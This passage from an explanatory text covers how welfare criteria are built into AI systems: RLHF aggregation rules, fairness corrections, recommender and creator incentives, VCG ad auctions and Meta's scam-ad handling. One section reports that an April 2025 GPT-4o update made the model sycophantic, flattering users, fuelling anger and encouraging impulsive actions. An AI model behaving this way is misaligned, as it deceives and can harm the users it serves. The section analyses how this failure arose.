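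This solution maximises expected welfare, not the welfare of expected returns, which depends on averages over runs that never took place. Siddique and colleagues say that fairness requires the welfare of expected returns, but the equivalence they prove is for expected welfare. For formulas that favour equality, the welfare of expected returns is always at least as high as expected welfare, so raising expected welfare raises the guaranteed minimum for the other. The best plan can still differ between the two, as it does for the repair crew. A designer who wants to maximise the welfare of expected returns can update people's weights as their expected totals change, as the Nash matching method does.

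Siddique and colleagues use the running totals to correct a system that has already learned to maximise total reward. A smaller model estimates how much each action would add to welfare. The correction then adjusts the probability of each action:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(welfare estimate / β)

A smaller β makes the correction stronger. Like the implied λ, β comes from a constraint, here a limit on how far the new behaviour may depart from the old. The correction can add little to the probability of an action that the original system almost never takes. Suppose one of two actions has the higher welfare estimate, and the difference between the estimates, divided by β, is 2. If that action's old probability was 0.2, its new probability is 0.65. If its old probability was 0.001, its new probability is only 0.007.

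In a simulation of managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, the corrected systems produced more balanced populations than any others, including systems trained on welfare from the start. In a farming simulation with four crops, the correction raised total reward from 700 to 804 for one training method, but raised the return from the worst-off crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. Training on welfare from the start with the same method raised that crop's return to 52 but lowered the total to 483. But with two other methods, training on welfare from the start also left the worst-off crop's return near zero.

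### Keeping providers viable

Recommendations also affect which content providers remain available to recommend later. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) modelled this in an early paper, *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*. In their model, providers leave unless they get enough engagement, and sending each user to the provider that suits them best can perform poorly in the long run.

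Suppose 90 users gain 10 points a week from a popular provider. Another 10 users gain 10 points from a specialist but only 2 from the popular provider. The specialist needs 15 viewers a week to continue.

- If every user gets their favourite, total welfare is 1,000 in the first week. The specialist then leaves, and the weekly total falls to 920.
- If the system sends 5 of the popular provider's users to the specialist, and they gain 8 points each, the total is 990 every week.

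The second policy is ahead by the end of the second week. Mladenov and colleagues treat the problem as matching users to providers under a constraint that the chosen providers stay viable. The 5 redirected users each lose 2 points a week, so a system could rotate which users it redirects so that the same people don't always lose. A short experiment might end before any provider left and so miss the benefit.

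### Learning welfare while acting

The methods so far need an estimate of how good each option is. *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2025) studies a policymaker who has to learn this from the results of earlier choices. In the basic model, the policymaker sets a tax or price for one person after another, and each person decides whether to buy. Social welfare is revenue plus a welfare weight times the buyers' own gains. The policymaker sees who buys but not how much they gain.

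Suppose the city rents out heaters for €10 and everyone accepts. They might all value a heater at exactly €10 and gain nothing, or they might value it at much more. To find out, the city has to try higher fees. If 60% would rent at €20, 30% at €30 and nobody at €40, and people value heaters in steps of €10, the average gain at the €10 fee is

10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = €9

The city can therefore learn how good a low fee is only by charging some people more, even if it already believes higher fees are worse.

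This slows learning. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure regret, the total welfare lost compared with the best fixed policy. They prove that regret must in general grow in proportion to T^(2/3) over T decisions, and they provide an algorithm that achieves this rate. When a system sees its reward directly and chooses from a fixed list, regret can grow in proportion to T^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, the welfare lost over a million decisions would be 10,000 units at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Regret can also grow at the slower rate when the objective is welfare, if people's valuations come from a stable distribution and welfare is a concave function of the price, so that each further increase in price helps less or hurts more.

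The operator learns from experimental fees at the expense of the people who face them, so it should count their losses. It should also avoid testing high fees mainly on people like Ben, whose gains the method already understates because it infers them from willingness to pay.

### Rewards written by language models

Staff who know what a programme should prioritise may not be able to write an objective in code. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate written priorities into reward functions for phone programmes such as ARMMAN's, which call mothers to encourage them to keep listening to automated health messages. The reward function assigns a value to each mother's listening, and a planning algorithm uses those values to decide whom to call.

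By default, the reward might count every mother equally. If a health worker asks to prioritize older mothers and low-income mothers, the language model writes code that gives these groups higher rewards. But the worker hasn't said how to trade one group's gains against the other's, and the code may also affect mothers the worker didn't mention.

Verma and colleagues separate writing the reward from choosing the trade-off:

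1. The language model proposes many candidate reward functions.
2. A simulation estimates who would benefit under each one.
3. A separate component scores each candidate on every part of the request, combines the scores with a social welfare function that the user has chosen, and selects the best.

Suppose one candidate improves listening by 12 points among older mothers and 2 among those on low incomes, while another improves it by 6 points in each group. The sum selects the first candidate, by 14 to 12. The product selects the second, by 36 to 24, and so does maximin, by 6 to 2.

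Verma and colleagues report that this method selected better-balanced rewards than leaving the choice to the language model. It also makes the trade-off visible, because the formula is outside the model, where staff can change it. The results still depend on the candidates the model proposes and on how well the simulation predicts mothers' behaviour. Before approving a reward, staff would need to see its predicted effect on every group, including younger mothers who might lose calls because of a request that didn't mention them.

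## Building the criterion into a language model

A language model that writes rewards for other systems has itself learned from a reward. For a chatbot, that reward comes largely from many people's judgements of its answers. Training has to combine these judgements, and the standard method does so with an aggregation rule, although its developers rarely thought of it as one when they chose it.

### How pooled judgements become a reward

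In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, predicts people's judgements. These are usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and developers pool everyone's choices before training the reward model. The language model starts out fine-tuned on examples of good answers. It then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting behaviour.

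A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly.

Both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B are worth u(A) and u(B) to a person, the chance that the person picks A is

σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. The formula describes one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently. When developers fit it to everyone's comparisons, they treat the whole group as one such person, and lasting disagreements between people as that person's inconsistency.

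Pooling people's comparisons also sets welfare weights, because someone who makes 300 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who makes 30. People who make none count only if a labeller shares their preferences.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about illness with or without a joke. In every 100 people, the joke raises the welfare of 80 by 1 unit each. The other 20 have been seriously ill, and the joke lowers their welfare by 6 units each. Joking therefore lowers total welfare by 120 − 80 = 40 units.

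The majority picks the joke in 73% of comparisons and the minority almost never does, so the joke wins 58.5% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the minority disliked it twice as much, the result would hardly change, because they already reject it nearly every time.

How often the trained model jokes depends on the strength of the penalty used in training. A model that starts out joking half the time will joke 58.5% of the time if the penalty is set so that it matches the pooled comparisons, and about 97% of the time if the penalty is a tenth as strong.

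### Welfare as an inner product

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate who gains and who loses from a model's behaviour. They assume that numerical features describe each answer, and that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of those features, where θ is the list of that person's weights.

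To extend the example, suppose half of all questions offer a choice between an answer with a joke and one without, and the other half between a detailed answer and a brief one. Everyone gains 2 from detail. The weights on humour and detail are then (1, 2) for the majority and (−6, 2) for the minority.

The model's impact is another list with one entry per feature:

ψ = average over questions of α · (p − ½)

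Here α is the difference in features between the two answers, and p is the chance that the model gives the first. A person's welfare, relative to a model that picks answers at random, is the inner product θ · ψ, found by multiplying the person's weights by the matching entries of ψ and adding the results. A model that always jokes and always gives detail has an impact of (¼, ¼), so the majority's welfare is 0.75 and the minority's is −1.

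| How the model chooses | Jokes | Detailed answers | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 58.5% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Follows a random person's true preference | 80% | 100% | 0.65 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

Welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, but it is a linear function of the impact. The achievable impacts form a simple shape, in this example a square with corners at ±¼. The developer can therefore find the best impact with linear optimisation and then work back to the parameters that produce it. The paper uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum.

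Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same effect as drawing a labeller at random for each question and giving the answer that labeller would pick. The first row of the table shows this procedure with labellers who sometimes choose inconsistently, and the second with labellers who never do. The proof applies only when the training questions have the same mix as the questions users ask and the model reproduces the fitted probabilities. A model that training has pushed to joke 97% of the time doesn't reproduce them, so it no longer behaves like a random labeller.

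A developer who records who made each comparison can correct the weights. In the example, giving the majority 55% instead of 80% of the weight on comparisons about jokes would make the fitted preference equal the true average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such reweighting can reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences. If everyone's labels count equally, at most one of these averages is possible.

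### Rules that give no reward for exaggeration

People who know how pooled RLHF works may misreport what they want, because when labels are noisy, misreporting can move the model toward their preference. For example, if everyone in the majority picked the joke every time instead of 73% of the time, the model would joke 80% of the time instead of 58.5%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting. Each question is decided by a vote that counts only which answer each person prefers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Examples include majority voting and random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly drawn person. Exaggerating a preference therefore has no effect, and voting for the answer one likes less can only reduce the chance of getting the preferred one. The lottery can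 also be built into a single model whose varied answers give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

The rules achieve this by ignoring how strongly people feel, which can greatly reduce welfare. If the minority's dislike of jokes rose from 6 to 20, the model would still joke 80% of the time under random dictatorship, and average welfare would fall to 0.02 when 1.30 was possible. Payments can sometimes induce people to report truthfully how strongly they feel, but RLHF has no such payments.

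### Welfare floors as extra weight

Maximising average welfare can also leave a minority badly off. Suppose the minority loses only 3 from jokes. Always joking now gives the highest average, 0.55, but the minority's welfare is −0.25, so they would be better off with a model that answered at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' remedy, harm-bounded alignment, maximises the average subject to a welfare floor for each person:

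maximise the weighted average of θ · ψ, with θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n

With every floor at zero, the model jokes 83% of the time. The minority's welfare rises to 0, the majority's falls from 0.75 to 0.67, and the average falls from 0.55 to 0.53.

Giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the floor produces the same solution. The minority's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.267, while the majority's stays at 0.80. At these weights the gains and losses from a joke cancel out, since 0.80 × 1 equals 0.267 × 3, so the model can mix the two answers. A feed with a minimum welfare requirement has an implied weight for the same reason.

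A floor of zero is a weak guarantee, because few people would be content with a chatbot that was merely no worse than random. Developers can set the floor higher, for example at each person's welfare under the random dictatorship. They can also ask people to accept a personal loss only in proportion to the gain to society, or limit how much welfare everyone else loses to accommodate one person.

### Tests on four sets of judgements

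Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to judgements about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The food data came from the Pittsburgh project and the kidney data from the research on unstable moral preferences. The table shows how much of the highest possible welfare a random dictatorship lost. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question.

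| Judgements | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are far below the theoretical worst case, and Wojtowicz and colleagues call them limited. But two-fifths is a lot to give up for honest reports, especially if few participants would have tried to manipulate the result.

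The chatbot data covered 2,387 annotators who had each given at least 20 responses. Pooled RLHF, the random dictatorship and even the rule with the highest average welfare each left some of them worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors removed these harms, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of this drop was due to a small number of people whose floors were binding.

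The guarantees are exact only if the features capture what people care about and stay fixed during training. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that the 15 features they used for chatbot answers are enough, and they acknowledge that a developer may not know which questions users will ask. They also tested a more flexible formula for welfare, which fit clearly better only for kidney patients. Wrongly assuming the simpler formula reduced welfare by at most 4% in any of the four cases.

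Measuring each person's preferences is a harder problem. The fitted preferences predicted 88% of people's other choices about kidneys, but only 75% for chatbot answers and 60% for trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. A welfare floor based on these estimates may therefore fail to protect people whose preferences were estimated wrongly.

The Bradley–Terry formula also estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a careless labeller appears to have milder preferences than a careful one. Adding up these estimates across labellers assumes that consistency means the same thing for everyone, which is a strong assumption because people often change their answers on difficult cases.

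### Distortion and max-min training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far preference training can fall short of the highest average welfare. Distortion expresses the shortfall as a ratio:

distortion = highest possible average welfare / average welfare under the method

In the joke example, the random dictatorship has a ratio of 0.60/0.44, or about 1.4. When the minority's dislike is 20, the ratio is 65. Distortion is the worst ratio across all possible sets of preferences, and it has no upper limit for random dictatorships. A low distortion would guarantee good results on average, but we could infer little from it about who benefits.

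Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to protect groups that a single reward model neglects. They learn a separate reward for each group, then train one language model to

maximise (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

This is maximin applied to groups instead of individuals. It prevents the developer from accepting a disaster for a small group to achieve a small gain for a large one.

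Max-min training doesn't always favour the group with the most at stake. In the original joke example, where the minority loses 6, maximising average welfare leaves the majority worse off, with 0.25 compared with the minority's 2.00. If we ignore the penalty, max-min training makes the model joke half the time, which gives both groups 0.50. Each person in the majority gains 0.25, and each person in the minority loses 1.50. Whether this is fairer depends on whether welfare levels are comparable between the groups, and here zero is only the welfare each group would get from random answers.

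### Choosing whose judgements to collect

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often have another model predict what people would say. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose spending a limited labelling budget where human judgements would most increase a social welfare function.

"Welfare" in their method means how accurately the training data represent someone's preferences. A person's score is 1 minus the average squared error of the predicted labels, and every human label reduces its own error to zero. The scores then go into the isoelastic formula. In the paper's main inequality-averse setting, the value of one more label is roughly proportional to

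expected error removed × the person's weight × (current score + 0.5)^(−6)

For example, a label from Ana, whose score is 0.9, might reduce the expected error by 0.3, while a label from Ben, whose score is 0.7, might reduce it by 0.2. Ben's gain counts about 2.5 times as much because the data represent him less well, so the system asks Ben. If the developer had doubled Ana's weight because the product was meant for people like her, the system would ask Ana instead.

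Ding and colleagues prove that repeatedly requesting the most valuable label and then updating the scores maximises estimated welfare for a given budget. In their training tests, using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on predicted labels and training only on correct ones. They measured the gap by how well the trained models predicted preferences. These tests used invented personas with synthetic preferences, so the saving in human labels may differ with real people.

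The method can also overlook people whose preferences every model predicts wrongly. It estimates errors by comparing the predicted label with the predictions of several other models. If all of them give a 90% chance that Ben prefers one answer, the expected error is 0.09. If Ben prefers the other answer, the true error is 0.81, but the low estimate makes the system unlikely to ask him. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen questions would help reveal such cases.

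### GTAlign and the meaning of model welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, treat a conversation as a game between the user and the model. The user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question. Before replying, the model writes a table of payoffs for both sides and chooses the combination that maximises

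W = √(U × L)

where U is user welfare and L is model welfare. Training rewards a similar product, calculated from these scores:

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning delay | 0.3 | – |
| Correct format for the reasoning | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

The second column, "model welfare", is a training score for good answers, economy and following the prescribed method. It does not measure whether the model has experiences or how they feel. The payoffs can also represent the provider's finances. The provider saves money on short answers under a flat subscription and earns more from long ones when customers pay by length. Zhu and colleagues show that a provider can change the model's replies by editing the payoff table during the conversation.

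The product can therefore rise without benefiting the user. If every component scores 0.8 except the two for reasoning, which score 0.5, then U is 0.80, L is 0.68 and W is 0.74. Perfecting the format and the payoff table raises L to 0.88 and W to 0.84, even if the user gets the same answer.

Zhu and colleagues report that GTAlign increased social welfare by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9% on the kinds of tasks used in training, and that users rated their satisfaction 11.3% higher. The quality and satisfaction figures are better evidence that users benefit, because the welfare measure includes the behaviour that the method directly trains. Neither U nor L includes people outside the conversation, so the method leaves out externalities.

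### How models allocate when asked

Operators may also use a finished language model to distribute work or money. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in this role. Each model assigned mathematics problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Each task represented an opportunity to work. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same recipients tended to do best, so that spreading the work evenly reduced the returns.

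Efficiency was the number of successes divided by the cost of the recipients' answers. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The score was efficiency times fairness, as in the AI Economist. The researchers also tested simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
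| Recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the top model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Models that people liked best in a popular chatbot ranking often did poorly. Shi and colleagues found that some of these models relied too heavily on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual results. Shorter reasoning made allocations less fair. Promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency by about 6 to 7 points. A few words in a model's instructions may change its distributive values, so an operator can't assume they are fixed.

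Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The table only partly supports this. All the models were less fair than random choice, but the most efficient reached 69.5, little more than half the efficiency of the simple rule that favoured the best returns. Both one-sided rules beat every model on the combined score, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. The models kept only the three most recent turns of history, so some of their results may reflect poor record-keeping rather than a preference for efficiency.

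The score contains a disputed value judgement about how much efficiency to give up for fairness. If it used the square root of fairness instead, the rule that favoured the best returns would score about 61 and the rule that equalised tasks about 38, reversing their order. A ranking like this measures how closely models follow the benchmark's own trade-off. An operator testing whether a model suits its needs would have to state its own formula and see whether the model follows it.

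### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The methods above differ in how they combine people's judgements, but they can all fail if those judgements are a poor guide to welfare. This happened with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. An update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

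OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The signals reward answers for being correct, helpful and safe, and for being liked by users. The update that the post examines added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the effect of the new signal.

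A calculation shows how such a shift can happen. In this example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher total score once approval has more than half the weight of the main signal. Although each signal can be useful on its own, as OpenAI says of the thumbs-down, the combination can still reward the wrong answer.

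OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

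A different aggregation rule would not have solved this problem. If approval is the measure of welfare and nearly everyone approves of flattery as they read it, the sum, max-min training and a welfare floor will all favour it. OpenAI needed a better measure, such as users' judgements some time after a conversation or a direct test for sycophancy. Users' later judgements would still leave out anyone targeted by the anger that the model had encouraged.

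### What OpenAI says about engagement

OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out engagement for its own sake as a goal but allows longer use that helps people.

The commitment states a purpose but includes no method for calculating benefit. Time spent doesn't show whether a conversation helped, so OpenAI has to decide which uses are beneficial and express that decision in reward signals and tests. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but the reward signals still produced a sycophantic model.

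## Keeping the allocation efficient when people respond to the rule

A city wants to give its spare heater to whoever would otherwise spend the most hours in the cold. Even though this criterion is sound, the city can allocate the heater poorly if it relies on residents to report their own hours. Ana, who would spend 5 hours in the cold, can claim 150 and get the heater ahead of Ben, who truthfully reports 120.

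People also change what they supply. Once creators see which kinds of posts a feed rewards, they make more of them, and advertisers who lose auctions rewrite their ads or open new accounts. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with both problems by looking for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce the outcome the designer wants.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

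If people can pay, the designer can use payments to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The simplest version is the Vickrey auction, described in Harvard CS 1360's course notes *The VCG Mechanism* (2026). The highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not what they pay. If Ana bids €400 for the heater and Ben bids €60, Ana gets it for €60.

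The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends this to any set of possible allocations. Write vᵢ(x) for the value of allocation x to person i.

1. Everyone reports their values.
2. The operator chooses the allocation x* with the highest total reported value.
3. Each person pays the cost that their presence imposes on everyone else:

pᵢ = (highest total the others could have without i) − (total the others get under x*)

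Subtracting this payment from the person's own value shows why honesty is best. Person i ends up with

vᵢ(x*) + (total the others get under x*) − (highest total the others could have without i)

The first two terms add up to the total value for everyone, and nothing person i reports can change the third. Person i therefore wants the operator to choose the allocation with the highest total, counting i's true values, and a truthful report leads the operator to do that. Truthful reporting is what economists call a dominant strategy: it is best for person i whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what their rivals will do.

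### An advertising slot that affects users

Suppose three advertisers want one slot in a feed, and the first one's advertisement is so intrusive that showing it costs users 5.

| Advertiser | Value of the slot | Cost to users | Value counting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the operator ignores users, the first advertiser wins and pays 7. If the operator counts users, the second advertiser wins and pays 5, the value the slot would have created without that advertiser, for a gain of 2.

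None of the three advertisers can do better by lying. The second wins at a price of 5 with any bid above 5, and loses its gain of 2 with any bid below that. The first would have to bid more than 12 to win. It would then pay 12 for a slot worth 10, because the second advertiser would lose 7 and users would lose 5. The third would have to bid more than 7 and would pay 7 for a slot worth 4.

Users don't bid in this auction, so it uses the operator's estimate of their cost. In the next table, the true cost stays at 5 and only the estimate changes.

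| Estimated cost to users | Winner | Price | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | First | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | Second | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | Second | 4 | 7 |

Truthful bidding is best in every row, even when the estimate is badly wrong, as long as the operator sets the estimate without looking at the bids. Any estimate above 3 selects the right winner here, so the estimate doesn't need to be very precise. But the operator earns most from an estimate just under 3, which lets the first advertiser win at a price of nearly 10, so an operator that keeps the payments has a reason to understate harm to users.

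Instead of estimating the harm to users, the operator could ask them about it and treat them as one more bidder. Under the VCG rule, users would then have to pay. The advertisers would get a value of 10 without the users and 7 with them, so the users would pay 3 to keep out an advertisement that would have harmed them by 5. Using an estimate avoids charging users to prevent harm to themselves, but it leaves the operator to judge how large that harm is.

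### Meta's ad auction

By 2014 Facebook was selling advertisements through a VCG auction, while search engines used a related design, according to Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*. Meta, Facebook's owner, gives each slot to the advertisement with the highest "total value". The marketing company behind Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* says the formula looks something like this:

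total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The action rate is the predicted chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as buying something. Suppose one advertiser bids €20 for a sale with a 1% chance and has a quality score of −€0.06, while another bids €8 for a sale with a 2% chance and has a score of +€0.02. Their totals are €0.14 and €0.18, so the lower bid wins. Social Media Today reproduces Facebook's statement that lower bids often win.

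Only the quality term resembles the cost to users in the slot example. The action rate converts a bid per sale into a value per showing, and it is as high for a purchase the viewer will regret as for one they will enjoy. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* lists inputs to the quality estimate, including checks for low-quality features and feedback from people who view or hide the advertisement. Meta's *Low Quality or Disruptive Experiences* prohibits sensational headlines and landing pages with little original content. These signals detect annoyance quickly but are less suited to detecting harm that a viewer discovers weeks later, such as losses from a fraudulent investment.

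Meta has come closest to charging advertisers for harm in its treatment of suspected fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the agency's 2025 reports on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, and since 2024 it has made advertisers it suspects with less certainty pay more to win auctions. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after Meta introduced these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

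A penalty equal to the loss a scam causes would drive out every pure scam, since the fraudster's gain is the users' loss. But Meta can only estimate the chance that an advertisement is a scam, whereas the fraudster knows. Suppose a fraudster expects to take €10 and Meta puts the chance of fraud at 60%. A penalty equal to the expected loss would be €6, so the fraudster would still profit whenever the best rival bid was below €4. The reports don't give the size of Meta's penalties, which go to Meta rather than to the victims.

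The documents also suggest that revenue limited how far Meta would act on its estimates. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. An internal estimate held that a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods, but Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

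### What outsiders can check

An advertiser knows its own bids, costs and results, but to check a VCG price it would also need its rivals' bids and the operator's estimates of action rates and quality. Search Engine Journal points out that advertisers can't tell when they are bidding against a penalised rival. Being unable to check the price weakens the case for honest bidding in practice, because the proof assumes that the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid. An operator that saw a bid of 7 could invent a rival bid of 6.90 to raise the price, and the winner couldn't detect it.

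Anyone can search Meta's advertisements in its public Ad Library, and Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. The documents in the Reuters reports describe staff repeatedly running the searches most popular with Japanese users and deleting advertisements that looked fraudulent, so that scams would be "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta removed those advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. But once a company knows which searches regulators run, regulators can learn little from the results about the rest of the system.

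A test purchase gives better evidence. Horwitz told resellers that he meant to break the rules, then bought advertisements through them that promised returns of 10% a week. The first went live within 20 minutes, and the advertisements drew more than three dozen inquiries. The experiment showed that such advertisements could run, but not how the auction had scored or priced them.

Checks in a single country can also mislead. When Taiwan required advertisers to prove their identity, Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries. Meta acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm had moved there along with the revenue.

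Competition may not be enough to replace such checks, even though users could leave a platform that understated harm. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2023) find that competition only partly protects users in a theoretical model of two platforms that learn from their users. A platform with many users has more data, which can make up for a worse algorithm, so people may stay even though a better service is possible. Sharing the data between platforms removes that advantage but creates a different problem, because each user would rather let others try the unfamiliar items.

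### Creators who choose what to make

Creators respond to a feed by deciding what to produce. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, treat this as a mechanism-design problem. The operator chooses a recommendation policy, creators respond according to their skills, costs and beliefs, and a social welfare function scores the result. Boutilier and his colleagues expect most users to simply pick what they like, and creators to think more strategically.

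Boutilier and colleagues imagine an all-powerful recommender that could assign each creator to a kind of content, much as a planner decides where to put clinics so that everyone lives near one. A real operator can only influence creators. When a video fails, its creator can't tell whether nobody wanted the subject, the video was poor or too many others had covered the same ground, but the operator usually can. The researchers suggest that the operator share some of this knowledge, for example by giving creators an estimate of the audience for a neglected subject. It would have to coordinate the advice, because two creators who hear about the same gap may both fill it. A creator might also ignore the advice in the hope that a rival will move instead.

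Payments can also influence creators, but schemes that seem sensible can backfire. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies payment schemes with two properties. They are merit-based, meaning that more relevant content earns at least as much as less relevant content. They are also monotone, meaning that the total paid to creators never falls when one creator's content becomes more relevant to a user. Schemes that pay for views or engagement typically have both.

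Suppose a platform has 20 users and 10 creators. Eleven users want football, and the other nine each have a different hobby. Each creator can cover one subject, and each user watches only one video. The platform pays €1 per viewer, split equally among the creators who cover that viewer's subject.

- If all ten creators cover football, each earns €11/10, or €1.10.
- A creator who switches to a hobby earns €1, so nobody switches.
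- If some creators have already chosen hobbies, each can still earn at least €1.10 by moving to football, so they all end up there.

The platform then serves 11 users when it could have served all 20. Yao and colleagues prove that every merit-based, monotone scheme leads to this result in games of this form. If users pay attention to the top K items and there are many creators, welfare is at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible level. This limit is one-half when K is 1 and five-sixths when K is 5.

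The proof assumes that slightly more than half the users share one interest and that every other interest has a single follower. It also assumes that production costs nothing, each creator serves one group, and the platform pays the same for every user. Larger niches can change the result. If the nine hobbyists formed three groups of three, a lone creator in one of them would earn €3. Seven creators would settle on football at about €1.57 each, one would serve each hobby, and every user would be served. The theorem therefore describes a danger to very small audiences more than a general failure of paying for views.

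To fix this, Yao and colleagues drop the monotone property. In their "backward rewarding" schemes, a creator's pay depends on their own relevance and on that of the creators ranked below them. When each user watches one item, the top creator earns the difference between their relevance and the runner-up's. Two equally good football creators would earn nothing from football fans, so one of them would gain by covering a hobby instead. The creators in the example then spread out and serve all 20 users.

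If the scheme's weights match the attention that users give to each position, each creator's pay equals what users would lose if that creator disappeared. This resembles the VCG rule, except that it pays creators for what they add instead of charging them for what they take from others. A creator who changes subject then gains as much in pay as users gain in welfare, and the two gains remain equal if production costs are subtracted from both. Yao and colleagues show that the best outcome is always stable under such a scheme. Creators may still settle on a worse outcome where none of them would gain by switching alone. In simulations, the new schemes produced higher welfare than the monotone ones.

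A creator who loses all income because a rival has caught up may see the scheme as unfair or stop investing in quality. Theoretical work is mixed on how much competition is useful. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) compares two recommendation rules meant to encourage effort. Under one, all producers compete for the same outcome, and the welfare the rule can guarantee falls as their number grows. The other avoids this by restricting competition, but the simplest way to reach its guarantee is to let one producer win every user. Boutilier and colleagues note that keeping several creators close together may raise quality because they have to compete for attention.

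### Allocation without payments

Many operators can't or shouldn't charge. If Ana and Ben both want the heater and the city takes no money, neither person's chance of getting it can rise with the need they report, or they would exaggerate. If the city always gives the heater to one or the other, each person's chance must be fixed in advance, as in a lottery. An even lottery makes it safe to report honestly, but it gives up nearly half of the benefit.

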